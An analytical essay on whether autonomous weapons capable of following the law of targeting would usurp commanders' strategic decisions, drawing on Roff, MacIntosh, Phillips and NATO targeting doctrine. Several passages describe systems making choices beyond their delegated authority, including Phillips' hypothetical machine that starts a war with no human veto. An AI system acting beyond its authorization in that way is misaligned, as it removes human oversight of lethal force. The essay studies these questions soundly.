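# Would autonomous weapons that can follow targeting law become strategic decision-makers?

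## Autonomous weapons, targeting law and the levels of military decision

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, and since 2014 governments have discussed them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Much of the debate concerns errors, such as a weapon mistaking a farmer for a fighter, and who should be blamed for them. In 2014 the political theorist Heather Roff raised a less familiar worry about weapons that work. She argued that picking lawful targets is strategic work, so a weapon able to do it would take over part of a commander's job. The usual view is that such weapons are force multipliers, tools that let the same number of people achieve more without changing who decides.

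The disagreement involves weapons engineering, treaty law and military staff terminology, and words such as "select", "attack" and "strategic" have a special meaning in each.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above follows the US Department of Defense's 2023 definition, which *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) calls the standard view. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from its operator, including weapons that the operator can still override.

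The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate includes promoting the law of war, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) how an autonomous weapon works. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed, sound or radar signals. It fires when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The person therefore does not know which object it will strike, or exactly where and when. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence, and a landmine counts as one. A drone that only steers itself towards a target someone has already picked does not count, and neither does a decision-support system, which is software that proposes targets or actions for a human to approve.

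A definition that covers both landmines and missile interceptors is very broad. Lundgren and Wood point out that, read literally, it would also cover trained combat dogs, and perhaps a chatbot that picks out foreign internet users and sends them propaganda. Some governments and scholars have preferred narrower definitions. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a wording it has since replaced. Lundgren and Wood suspect that this wording served mainly to let Britain say it had no autonomous weapons. They also criticize a 2022 definition by the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, under which an autonomous weapon must be able to change its own internal states and may also be able to change its own rules. They argue that no military could test such a weapon well enough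 to use it lawfully, so the definition alone would rule out lawful autonomous weapons.

The same objection applies to Roff's question. If a weapon counts as autonomous only when it understands what its commanders are trying to achieve, then every autonomous weapon is already close to being a strategist. The broad definition leaves the question open, which is a good reason to keep it.

Diplomats have ended up close to the broad version. On 4 September 2026 the CCW's group of government experts agreed by consensus to characterize a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", able to identify, select and engage a target with lethal results and without intervention by a human operating the system. The legal scholar Aurel Sari considers the words "operating together" a problem. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*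 (2026), on the European Journal of International Law's blog EJIL: Talk!, describes a network in which one sensor detects a possible target, software elsewhere processes the data, and whichever launcher is most suitable at the time fires. The parts that make up "the weapon" may then change from one strike to the next. This matters for establishing who chose the target, because the choice may be made in a computer that carries no warhead. The text's legal status is also unsettled. A conference in November 2026 gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument and, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports, postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding.

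### Three weapons on a scale

Autonomous weapons differ in how much people decide before activation and how much they leave to the machine afterwards. Three cases show the range.

Many warships carry a close-in weapon system, a fast-firing gun that serves as a last defence against missiles. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, explains that a human operator normally identifies the incoming missiles or aircraft and fires at them. When too many arrive at once, the operator can turn on an automatic mode in which the computer targets and fires, and can stop it with an override switch. By then people have limited the system to one kind of target, the airspace around the ship and the few minutes of the attack, so the computer decides only which incoming missiles to shoot at and when.

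The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile that circles over an area until it detects a certain type of radar and then destroys it. Its manufacturer describes it as fully autonomous, according to the US Congressional Research Service (CRS), and Israel has exported it to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey. The Harpy has more latitude than the ship's gun because it searches a wider area for longer, and nobody chooses in advance which particular radar it will hit. But it doesn't weigh whether a target should be attacked. Horowitz notes that it will destroy a radar whether it stands on a military base or on top of a school. Whoever launches the Harpy has already decided that radars of that type, in that area, are worth destroying that day.

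The last case is hypothetical. Horowitz imagines an "operational" system that would stand in for commanders and their staffs. It would estimate the chances of winning, plan an operation and direct other forces, human or robotic, to make particular attacks. A commander using a modest version of such a system might tell it to keep supplies from reaching the enemy's front line for two weeks, give it a fleet of drones and a list of legal limits, and leave it to act alone. The system might bomb bridges, burn fuel depots or hunt trucks on the road. It might spare one bridge because friendly troops will need it later. The commander has set the aim, and the system works out what to attack and in what order.

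In 2016 Horowitz knew of no such system even in research, and doubted that militaries would trust one with more than an advisory role. Current uses still resemble the ship's gun. The ICRC finds that militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and almost always with a human supervisor who can step in. Mines are a major exception. But the ICRC also sees a widening range of targets, more offensive loitering munitions, work on swarms, and the rapid spread of AI into how staffs find and choose targets.

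### The rules on attack

The same body of law governs all three weapons. Its main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel, among others, never ratified it, but the ICRC regards the rules that follow as customary law, which binds even states that have not ratified the treaty. Under Article 49, any act of violence against the enemy counts as an attack, even in self-defence, so firing a ship's gun at an incoming aircraft is an attack.

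**Distinction**, in Article 48, permits attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians who take no such part, and Article 41 protects soldiers who have surrendered or whose wounds leave them defenceless. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralization would offer a definite military advantage at the time.

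Some objects, such as tanks, warships and military radars, contribute to military action by their nature. Others do so only through their location, purpose or use, and sometimes only for an hour. These can include a hill, a hotel that houses troops, or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A strike that arrives after the bus has returned to civilian use hits a civilian object. The ship's gun and the Harpy search for objects that are military by nature. The supply-cutting system could hardly do its job without attacking objects that are not, such as bridges and requisitioned trucks.

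The rule of **proportionality**, in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57, prohibits an attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. It compares expected harm, including foreseeable indirect harm, with expected advantage, so an attack is not unlawful merely because it turns out badly and may be unlawful even if, by luck, it kills nobody. The treaty sets no ratio for weighing civilian lives against military advantage.

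**Precautions in attack**, in Article 57, are duties on the people who plan or decide upon an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. Under Article 57(3), an attacker who could gain a similar military advantage from any of several objectives must choose the one that seems likely to endanger civilians least. Following this rule requires some idea of what each target is worth to the war effort.

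The ICRC insists that humans must make all these judgements. An autonomous weapon needs no further human input once it is running, so its users have to make them when they activate it, for every strike it might carry out. People disagree about how much of a war a person or a machine must understand to make these judgements properly.

### Levels of war and command

Military staffs sort decisions into three levels. The tactical level covers single engagements, the operational level covers campaigns, and the strategic level covers the aims of the war and the resources committed to achieving them.

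Suppose an invader has occupied one province of a country. The country's government makes strategic decisions when it chooses to fight for the province, stop at the old border, and commit half the army. The general in charge makes an operational plan to isolate the invading troops before a ground assault by cutting their supply routes across a river, first the bridges and then the ferries. An aircrew destroying one of the bridges makes tactical choices, such as attacking at dawn and approaching from the side that spares the village on the near bank.

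The level of a decision doesn't depend on the rank of the person who makes it. A prime minister who picks the hour of a single raid is making a tactical decision. The levels are also connected. The aircrew can see for itself that its target is a bridge, but the reason to destroy it, and to destroy it before the ferries, comes from the general's plan. That plan makes sense only if the government really does want the province back and nothing more.

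Command and control is how a commander directs forces towards a mission across these levels. Command is the authority to give orders and the responsibility for what follows. Control consists of the reports, communications, limits and approvals that keep what the forces do in line with what the commander intends. No general can approve every shot, so commanders delegate by giving subordinates authority to act within limits. A brigade commander, for example, might be allowed to strike vehicles but need permission to strike a bridge.

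Delegated authority is different from ability. A junior officer may know which bridge should be destroyed but lack the authority to order it. A commander can also give a weapon wide latitude that it cannot use well, which is the more worrying case with machines.

### What "strategic" can mean

People call a weapon strategic for at least three reasons, and arguments about autonomous weapons slide easily from one to another.

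The most familiar sense of "strategic" concerns effects. Long-range nuclear missiles are strategic weapons because of what they can do to a country, even though they make no strategic decisions. Much less powerful weapons can have strategic effects by accident. If a ship's gun in automatic mode shot down an airliner, the incident might bring a new enemy into the war, even though the gun's computer had only matched a radar track to a profile.

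A system makes strategic choices if it settles what to attack, and in what order, to serve the aims of a war. This is called strategic agency, and it implies neither consciousness nor moral responsibility. Lundgren and Wood prefer not to call weapons "agents", because for them agency includes the capacity to take responsibility. The ICRC objects even to talk of a machine's "decision", arguing that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. Both warnings are sensible, but the practical question remains, because the commander who decided to launch the supply-cutting system picked none of its targets.

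The remaining sense is responsibility, meaning who answers for the choice. Even among people, the person who chooses is often not the one who answers for the choice. For example, a staff officer draws up a list of targets, but the commander who signs it is responsible. Sometimes no one is held responsible. Horowitz notes that after a US Patriot missile battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003, no one was held personally accountable for the malfunction. So a machine's inability to stand trial does not show that it makes no strategic choices.

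Roff's claim about choices is harder to establish than it first looks, because the supply-cutting system is, strictly speaking, working at the operational level, and someone else decided what the war was for. Such a system would be a strategist only if choosing targets within a campaign also decided, at least in part, what the war was for and how much could be sacrificed for it. Would a weapon that could follow targeting law have to make such choices, or could people set its aims and limits tightly enough that it remained a tool? If it did have to make them, what would happen to command, accountability for wrongful attacks, and governments' ability to keep a war from growing?

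## The argument that a law-abiding autonomous weapon would be a strategist

### One soldier doing the work of many

Armed forces want autonomous machines largely because soldiers are scarce and expensive and can be killed. In *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, the roboticists Arkin and Sukhatme (2015) list force multiplication as the first attraction. They expect one soldier to do the work of many, so that operations need fewer people and cost less, and governments can more easily avoid conscription. The machines can also stay out longer, cover a larger area, and let a soldier see and strike from further away. The side that has them should therefore suffer fewer casualties.

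Their examples are mostly routine. A bomb-disposal technician who now steers one robot by remote control might run several. One soldier might launch a swarm of scouting drones with little effort. Lorries might drive themselves through dangerous territory. In these cases, someone has already decided that a bomb needs defusing or an outpost needs supplies, and the machine reduces the labour needed to do it.

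The same reasoning applies to weapons. A general who wants to wear down an enemy's air defences might once have needed forty aircrews, and might now need four operators and a hundred drones. The general still chooses the aim, rules out some targets and is responsible for the result. Generals have always relied on subordinates they could not direct from moment to moment, and a lieutenant who has lost radio contact also has considerable autonomy. On this view, an autonomous weapon is another subordinate, one that costs less than a lieutenant and follows orders more reliably.

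None of Arkin and Sukhatme's examples tests this, because none of their machines picks something to destroy. In *Autonomous weapons*, Roff (2015) pressed the point against people who think of such weapons as smarter smart bombs. A smart bomb is precise in the sense that it will probably land on the spot a person has marked with a laser or coordinates. An autonomous weapon would pick the spot itself. For Roff, "the very choice of target is the issue," whether the weapon then drops a smart bomb there or a dumb one.

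### Roff's argument step by step

Roff (2014) made the fuller version of the argument a year earlier, in *The Strategic Robot Problem*. Much of the debate then was about whether a machine could spare civilians, and she objected that people were ignoring how armed forces come to have targets in the first place. Her argument has roughly five steps. Steps 2, 4 and 5 come from the article's abstract, and steps 1 and 3 are a reconstruction of what connects them.

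1. An attack is lawful only if it has a lawful target, and when the target is a thing rather than a person, it must be a military objective.
2. Armed forces generate their military objectives through a targeting process, the staff work that turns political and military aims into approved targets.
3. A weapon able to follow targeting law on its own, wherever the war took it, would have to do this staff work itself.
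4. Making target lists in this way is "inherently strategic".
5. A machine that took over the work would undermine existing command and control and make the humans redundant.

Roff concludes that there are both prudential and moral reasons for caution about giving machines more autonomy in war.

The argument doesn't assume that anyone can build such a weapon. Roff (2015), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus Ad Bellum Proportionality*, cites the earlier article for the critics' view that no machine could be programmed, or could learn, to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Together, the argument and the critics' view create a dilemma for people who favour these weapons. Either the machine can't make the judgements the law requires, and nobody should use it, or it can, and it is doing the commander's job.

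In the law of war, a military objective is an object, such as a bridge, but in military planning an objective is usually an aim, such as holding the line of the river. Roff describes how militaries "create military objectives, and thus identify potential targets", which fits the second meaning better. If the argument shifts from the first meaning to the second, then the legal requirement that a target be a lawful object doesn't by itself require a weapon to form aims. The two meanings are still connected, because the military advantage in destroying a bridge depends on what the army is trying to do. The argument therefore depends on how much of the army's purpose a weapon would have to understand, which varies with the task.

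### A radar and a river

Suppose an air force launches a munition programmed to attack one type of radar, inside a square thirty kilometres across, between midnight and four in the morning. People have already decided that enemy air defences matter more tonight than enemy artillery, and that those defences depend on this type of radar. They have also checked who lives in the square. The munition detects a signal and dives at its source. Roff (2016), in *Distinguishing autonomous from automatic weapons*, argues that a person selected the target by programming the type of radar and drawing the square, so the weapon selects nothing and is "hunting for a preselected target". She calls such weapons automatic, so her definition of "autonomous" is narrower than the US Department of Defense's.

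Suppose an army gives a system a single order, to stop an enemy brigade of four thousand soldiers from crossing a river. The system could destroy the two bridges, burn the brigade's fuel, wait to attack the engineers who bring up pontoons, or kill soldiers on the approach road until the rest turn back. Any of these might satisfy the order, but they would kill different people, and different numbers of them. Destroying the bridges would also cut the road from the town on the far bank to its hospital and leave the army without its own way across next month. And if the brigade is assembling just inside a neighbouring country that has stayed out of the war, the surest way to stop it might be a strike that brings that country into the war.

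The system also has to guess the enemy's next move. In her article on going to war, Roff describes a commander who expects pressure on the enemy's right flank to force a retreat to a rear position, and so tries to place troops there before the fighting starts. Bombing the northern bridge would be a waste if it only sent the brigade south to a ford. The river system has to write its own target list instead of working from an existing one, as the radar munition does.

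The radar munition and the river system differ in how broad their orders are. This differs from the line Roff drew in 2016, at weapons that can learn and change their own sub-goals after launch, which she thought "truly select" their targets. Her line fits the contrast less well, because a munition that learned to detect radars better would still only hunt radars, and a river system running on fixed planning software would still choose among bridges, fuel and people. Her remarks in an interview later that year, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons* (2016), fit it better. She proposed asking what task people are handing over, how broad it is, and how much they know and control before they let the machine start. She had also built a database of about 250 weapon systems from the five largest arms-exporting countries, which scored them separately on moving around, finding a target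 that somebody had set, and changing or updating their goals. A radar munition would score well on finding its target and close to zero on setting goals, while the river system would need both abilities.

### The soldier who plans nothing

Infantry soldiers apply the rule of distinction every day without planning a war. A private shoots at a man with a rifle, holds fire when the man drops it and raises his hands, and need not know why the battalion wants the village. Roff's own comparison supports this objection. She likens truly autonomous weapons to soldiers choosing what to shoot at or working out how to "take a hill", which any staff officer would call tactical decisions.

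Her best reply is that the private can manage with so little because other people have already chosen the village, told the platoon who was likely to be in it and issued rules about when to shoot. In the 2016 interview, Roff called the targeting process a "much broader loop" than pulling a trigger. Many people in it form goals and vet targets, and the use of any one weapon is a small part. A machine could rely on the same preparation, but it would then be doing a private's job under the kind of orders a private receives. The river system is attractive because it can operate without that preparation and those orders.

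Even a private needs to understand a great deal about people to identify lawful targets. Roff quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that "'combatant' is not a visual category". Fighters without uniforms become lawful targets through what they do, and soldiers judge this from a lifetime of knowing how people behave. In *LAWS and the Law* (2024), Kevin Schieman of the US Military Academy at West Point argues more generally that following abstract rules such as the laws of war is far more demanding than it looks, partly because it takes "global reasoning". Philosophers of mind use phrases like this for thinking in which anything one knows might be relevant. For example, a man digging beside a road at night may be laying a bomb or clearing a drain, and no fixed list of visible features can show which he is doing.

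This is good evidence that a machine fit to replace the private would understand a great deal about the world, but not that it would be a strategist. The private has global reasoning too, yet doesn't decide strategy. A weapon with a soldier's narrow orders could presumably follow the rule of distinction as a soldier does. The rule of proportionality gives the argument more support, because it requires some idea of an attack's military value.

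### Working from somebody else's list

A weapon may not need to understand the law, because people can give it a list or a description of targets and make the legal judgements themselves. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that the law doesn't require a weapon to have intentions, only that commanders can reasonably foresee what it will do. By that standard, the radar munition can be used lawfully even though it can't apply the law. Roff's problem arises only for weapons that are supposed to follow the law themselves.

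Most autonomous weapons in service rely on people's judgements and mainly attack things that are military by nature. In a working paper on target selection, Sari (2026) expects this to change as machine learning lets weapons process several data streams at once and recognize targets in more changeable environments.

A list of targets goes out of date. Roff pointed out in the interview that as more time and distance separate a person's decision to send a weapon from the strike, more can change on the ground, and that person can more easily say afterwards that nobody intended the result. An hour-old description of a radar is fine, but some lorries on a week-old list of ammunition carriers may now be carrying food.

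Commanders can avoid this by limiting the weapon to a small area and a few hours, or by keeping the target list up to date, which takes people and a radio link that the enemy will try to jam. But if they want a weapon that can spend a week out of contact, searching for things that are only sometimes military, they will have to let it revise the list itself. The law gives them no reason to choose such a weapon, though they might want one for military reasons.

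### How strategic is a target list?

"Inherently strategic" is too strong a description even for a weapon that writes its own target list, because choosing targets may not be strategy. A captain on a planning staff who proposes striking fuel depots is not a strategist, and under the usual division into tactical, operational and strategic levels, the river system is at most an operational planner. Its owners could also rule out the worst choices in advance, for example by forbidding strikes across the border or requiring permission to attack bridges.

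A weaker claim still holds, that a machine would need some of the understanding used in strategic decisions just to know when to stop and ask. Which choices are strategic depends on circumstances, and nobody can list them all in advance. The captain who notices that one of the depots belongs to a neutral country's oil company takes the matter to a colonel, and recognizing that the decision is above a captain's rank requires some strategic understanding. A machine without that understanding would sometimes settle a strategic question while obeying a tactical order.

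Roff's 2015 article on going to war gives another reason to think that means and ends are hard to keep apart. Its subject is *jus ad bellum*, the part of just war theory that deals with when a state may fight, and there "proportionality" is a test of the whole war instead of a single attack. Roff treats a war as a series of rounds. In each round, at time Tᵢ, fighting does some good, b, and some harm, h. A response to an aggressor is proportionate only if the total over all the rounds is not negative:

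P = Σ [b(Tᵢ) − h(Tᵢ)] ≥ 0

b includes only goods connected with the just cause, while h includes every foreseeable harm. The rounds depend on one another, because what a state does in one changes what its enemy does in the next. If the war has a single round, defending a border with robots alone seems to add almost nothing to h. Roff thinks the harms outweigh the goods once a government counts the arms race that would follow and the hatred that killing by machine provokes, which makes peace harder to negotiate.

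That conclusion is shaky. Roff calls her arguments "conjectural", puts no numbers into the formula and relies heavily on reactions to American drones, which people fly. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, replies that the weaker side resents any imbalance, whether in numbers, ground or technology, and that a state with a just cause needn't give much weight to what its attacker thinks of its methods. But the formula's structure matters for target selection whichever of them is right. A strike on the brigade inside the neutral country saves lives in this round and may add an enemy in the next. A system whose orders were only about a river would, by choosing that strike, have changed how much harm the war will do and perhaps whether it is still worth fighting.

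### Ability and authority

Being able to do strategic work would not give a machine a commander's powers. In their study of autonomous weapons and targeting, Cherry and Johnson (2021) note that the US military defines command and control as authority that a designated commander exercises. A machine would not become a designated commander by being good at choosing targets. It could draw up a list of targets, as staff officers do, for the general to approve, change or reject.

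Roff therefore needs a further premise to show that machine-made lists undermine command. The most likely one is that people stop exercising their authority once the machine is there. If the system produces three hundred targets a day, each with reasons that nobody has time to read, the general's signature becomes a formality. The humans are then redundant in much the way she feared, even though their formal authority has not changed. Only evidence about how commanders and staffs behave can settle whether this happens.

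Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue instead that artificial intelligence will make people more important in war. A summary by Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, divides a decision into data about the situation, prediction from the data, judgement about how best to act given one's goals and values, and action. At the river, the data might be drone pictures of the far bank. The prediction might be that the brigade will try the northern bridge at dawn, and the judgement might be that stopping it is worth losing the bridge but not the village next to it. As machine learning makes prediction easier, people use more of it, and they then need more good data and clear judgement to go with it. An army that can predict fifty crossings, for example, has to judge how much each one matters.

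Goldfarb and Lindsay call the overall effect of AI on decision-making "indeterminate", because an army may make many more predictions without performing any better. Because good data and clear judgement are often missing in war, they expect military organizations to become more complicated and enemies to attack both the data and the judgement. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), their earlier version of the argument, described human judgement as both an organizational strength and a "strategic liability".

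This counts against Roff's word "redundant", but it supports her view of what choosing targets involves, since deciding whether destroying a bridge justifies the harm to a village takes judgement. Even as judgement becomes more valuable, an army short of time and good officers may act on the AI's predictions without exercising it. Goldfarb and Lindsay also treat AI as a form of statistical prediction, whereas Roff's argument concerns a machine that can plan. Such a machine would take over part of the work that Goldfarb and Lindsay reserve for people.

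### MacIntosh's defence of automated war

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh thinks machines could and should take over much of this work. *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation* (MacIntosh 2014) begins with how armies and courts divide moral labour. A private has fewer responsibilities than a corporal, and a commander-in-chief decides when and how to make war. Since nobody has to master all of morality or war, no robot has to either. People at each level carry out the decisions of the level above almost as automata would, and MacIntosh sees no objection to replacing them with real automata. These would also be free of the bias, exhaustion and weakness of will that lead people to break rules they accept.

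MacIntosh then describes situations in which nobody should be able to reconsider once a weapon is on its way. A commander may think more clearly while planning than in the confusion of the fight. If people can recall a weapon by radio, an enemy can hack it. An aircraft carrier's crew might set the ship's defences to shoot at anything on the radar, starting with whatever is large, fast and close and isn't broadcasting a civilian signal, because nothing else should be there.

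MacIntosh distinguishes applying rules that serve a goal from choosing goals as valuable in themselves, a distinction that defenders of the force-multiplier view badly need. A machine can't choose goals in this sense until it has interests of its own, so people still choose the goals and the machine supplies the means of achieving them.

In the river example, however, the task falls on both sides of that line. The order "Stop the brigade" sets a goal but doesn't specify how many villagers killed, bridges destroyed or new enemies made would be acceptable in achieving it, and the system can't choose among means without some answer. Commanders could set these trade-offs in advance, and would then have made the strategic decisions themselves. But few of them could say beforehand how many lives a crossing is worth, and even fewer would want to put it in writing. The software would have to decide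 any trade-offs they left out.

MacIntosh is also optimistic about who will be giving the orders. He assumes a commander with morally acceptable goals, and suggests that war may be dying out and that Russia and China have begun to align themselves with the West. He wrote this in November 2014, eight months after Russia annexed Crimea. At the end, MacIntosh partly admits the weakness, and would withdraw the whole argument if he didn't believe that most users of these weapons will belong to decent political systems that also try to settle grievances peacefully. Even in his example of an almost fully automated campaign against the world's last terrorists, the president chooses the targets, drawing up the kill list on Monday morning, and people check from time to time that the algorithm is still correct.

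### Could a machine have authority to start a war?

The weapons in Roff's argument fight in wars that people have begun. Phillips imagines a system that a state activates in peacetime to watch armed groups around the world and strike if necessary. The system pieces together evidence of an imminent attack, establishes that diplomacy can't prevent it, and sends its machines. They spare civilians, capture people when they can, and kill only when they have to. The human members of the armed forces may be notified, but too late to intervene. The operation goes about as well as it could, and Phillips asks, "Who went to war here?"

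Just war theory requires that a proper authority, normally a state that represents its citizens, decide to fight. Phillips argues that the system can't be one, even if the state authorized it in advance, much as states authorize other bodies to act in their name. Real authorization, Phillips says, includes a veto, and in the story nobody can object in time. Drawing on the philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji, Phillips holds that citizens should be able to call off a war that others fight in their name, and that the people the war is meant to help should have the same power. If Kuwaitis had objected to the Gulf War, for instance, that would have been a good sign that America was wrong to fight it.

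Phillips also takes seriously the opposing view that if a machine's wars met every other condition of justice, perhaps the requirement of a proper authority should be dropped. Human authorities have a poor record, and Phillips finds it hard to imagine a competent machine starting the Iraq War. The chapter does not settle whether to drop the requirement.

The argument depends mostly on the humans having no veto, a condition Phillips wrote into the story. They can't change the system's course because, "after all, it is autonomous". But autonomy as usually understood doesn't rule out a veto, since an autonomous weapon may have an override. A naval captain with standing permission to return fire also commits the state without asking the capital first. Governments accept this because they have limited when the captain may fire and can order the captain to stop.

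In the 2016 interview, Roff mentioned what Britain's defence ministry calls the "empty hangar problem", in which someone looks inside a hangar and finds that the aircraft has decided to go to war. She thought this would never happen, because people will always decide to use these systems. Phillips describes how it could happen without the aircraft rebelling, if someone had decided to use it years earlier, but in terms so general that they left almost everything undecided.

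### Control as rules and processes

In 2024, after a conference in Vienna on regulating autonomous weapons, Roff returned to the question of what people can delegate. Her essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (CERL), *Magnifying human confusion*, is about "meaningful human control", a phrase diplomats and campaigners often use. Richard Moyes of the British disarmament group Article 36 coined it in 2013, and Roff began working on the idea with him the next year. She complains that people have since taken it to mean that a human must press a button for every shot. She argues that nobody has ever had such physical control over a weapon, from slings to nuclear missiles, because a weapon is out of its user's hands once launched. She and Moyes meant the rules, processes and institutions by which people manage a war, which apply before, during and after it.

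She takes two terms from US military doctrine. Positive control is the assurance that forces will carry out authoritative instructions, and negative control is the prevention of any unauthorized use. Neither requires a person to pull the trigger. Her example is a combat aircraft that flies to given coordinates, assesses the threats there with its own computers, picks a munition, fires and flies home. She writes that such an aircraft may or may not be permissible. The presence of a person proves little about whether it is, and she thinks it illogical, even immoral, to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate system merely because there "was a human somewhere".

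Authorization is the deciding factor in this account. People in a chain of command hold different amounts of authority, and they can delegate some of it, permissibly or impermissibly. Roff calls permissible delegation "the rub when it comes to AWS" (autonomous weapon systems). She thinks complaints about technical limits, human dignity and breaches of law are often really worries about permissible delegation. She doesn't say where permissible delegation ends, a subject she considers too large for the essay.

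This departs sharply from her 2016 position that governments should ban outright any weapon that truly selects its targets, and it weakens the last step of the 2014 argument. If command consists of rules about who may do what, a machine that draws up a target list undermines command only if the person who delegated the task had no right to do so or didn't know how far it extended. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, had already treated the alliance's targeting procedures, which Roff expected machines to take over, as a way to keep autonomous weapons under human control. In a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) similarly urges American policymakers to define appropriate human judgement for the whole engagement instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activation.

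Rules of this kind work only if someone can tell where a choice was made. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes agency in targeting as distributed across people and networked systems in several locations, and warns against treating this as a simple problem to fix. When a target is selected through many screens and programs, everyone involved may have followed the rules even though nobody chose the target in any ordinary sense.

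Whether the river system makes strategic decisions depends on whether its commander can write a detailed enough order. A defensible order would specify which kinds of target the system may attack without asking, which side of the border it must stay on, how much civilian harm it may risk, when its authority ends and what it must refer back. A commander who can write all that still decides the strategy and delegates only the work of carrying it out, much as the force-multiplier view promises. Some commanders won't be able to, because the fight is too fast or too unfamiliar to foresee. If they delegate anyway, the system will make strategic choices that nobody meant to leave to it.

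## Who selects targets in practice: military doctrine and field research

Roff argues that armed forces generate their targets through a targeting process, and that this work is inherently strategic. Both claims can be checked, because militaries publish a good deal about the process and at least one outside researcher has spent time with the people who run it.

### The six phases

*AJP-3.9*, NATO's doctrine on joint targeting, last revised in 2021, defines targeting as selecting and prioritizing targets and matching a response to each. Staffs may bomb a target, but they may also jam it, hack it or try to persuade it, which is why NATO's sample categories include "General Public" and "Friendly or Neutral Media". Calling something a target therefore doesn't make it lawful to attack.

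Target selection begins before the targeting cycle, when the North Atlantic Council decides to intervene, sets the aims and approves "target sets", which are broad categories such as air defences, electric power or military leadership. Every NATO member state has a representative on the Council. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), who commands NATO's operations, proposes the sets and needs the Council's approval to add one. The commander of the joint task force, the general or admiral running the campaign, makes most of the remaining decisions.

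| Phase | Who decides, and at what level | What passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intent, objectives and guidance | Task force commander (operational), within limits set by the Council and SACEUR (strategic) | A targeting annex to the campaign plan, with the target sets, limits on civilian harm, standards of identification and who may approve which attacks |
| 2. Target development | Intelligence staff propose targets, and a board under the task force commander validates them (operational) | Lists of valid targets, restricted targets and things nobody may strike |
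| 3. Capabilities analysis | Staff recommend means of attack (operational) | A draft priority list, with suggested weapons and estimates of civilian harm |
| 4. Commander's decision | Task force commander (operational) | A ranked target list, which is a formal order to attack, divided among the air, land, sea and other component commands |
| 5. Planning and execution | Component commanders and their units (tactical) | Orders to crews, and then the attack |
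| 6. Assessment | Staffs at the tactical and operational levels | Reports back up the chain, with advice to strike again, stop or try something else |

The phases overlap, and staffs often go back to an earlier one. The task force commander must refer politically sensitive targets to SACEUR or the Council, and only the authority that placed a restriction on a target can lift it. Each member state can also refuse to let its own forces take part in a particular attack.

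### One railway bridge

Suppose an enemy has seized the eastern part of a NATO country and supplies its troops by a railway that crosses a river. Passenger trains use the line too.

The Council decides that NATO will restore the old border but not carry the war into the enemy's territory. The target sets it approves include "Transportation/lines of communication". Nobody at the meeting mentions the bridge, but it is now a kind of target NATO may attack, while a similar bridge on the enemy's side of the border is not.

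In phase 1, the task force commander decides to cut off the occupying troops for three weeks before a ground assault. NATO will then need the railway for its own supplies, so the commander wants any damage to be repairable.

In phase 2, analysts study the railway as a system, estimating how much ammunition arrives by train, how else it could travel, and how fast enemy engineers could make repairs. Cherry and Johnson cite an example from the US military's law of war manual, in which hitting the track away from inhabited areas may disable a rail network as effectively as hitting a station near civilians. The analysts therefore consider a stretch of open track, but the enemy could relay it in a day, while rebuilding the bridge would take a month. The validation board then asks whether the bridge is a lawful target, whether destroying it serves the commander's plan, and what would happen if NATO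 left it alone. The board puts the bridge on the restricted list, forbids any attack while a passenger train is near, and records who may lift the restriction.

Phase 3 is largely technical. Specialists calculate which weapon to use, and how many, to drop one span without wrecking the piers. They estimate how many civilians would die in a strike at noon and in one at two in the morning. Someone suggests hacking the rail signals instead, but the enemy could run trains without them. In phase 4, the commander ranks the bridge third on the list for the following night and assigns it to the air component. One government won't let its aircraft strike the bridge, so another country's squadron gets the job.

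In phase 5, the squadron plans its route and takes off. A passenger train is running late, and the crew waits eleven minutes for it to clear the bridge. Phase 6 starts with photographs of a span lying in the river, which confirm the physical damage. It is also easy to see that trains have stopped crossing, but it takes longer to find out whether the troops at the front are running short of ammunition. If lorries have started using a road bridge to the south, the staff may propose attacking that next, and the cycle begins again.

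It is hard to say who selected the railway bridge. The Council chose the category of target, and the commander chose the purpose. Analysts found the bridge, a board accepted it, the commander ranked it, and the crew chose the minute of the strike. An autonomous weapon sent to destroy the bridge would replace only the crew.

### Targets that turn up late

Attacking the bridge is an example of deliberate targeting, in which staffs know a target exists and plan the attack in advance. They may schedule the attack for a set time or keep it on call, as they might for a missile launcher they expect to leave its hiding place at some point. Dynamic targeting is for targets that staffs find, or decide to attack, too late to plan the attack in advance, usually within the current 24 hours. Some of these targets are already on a list, while others are unexpected.

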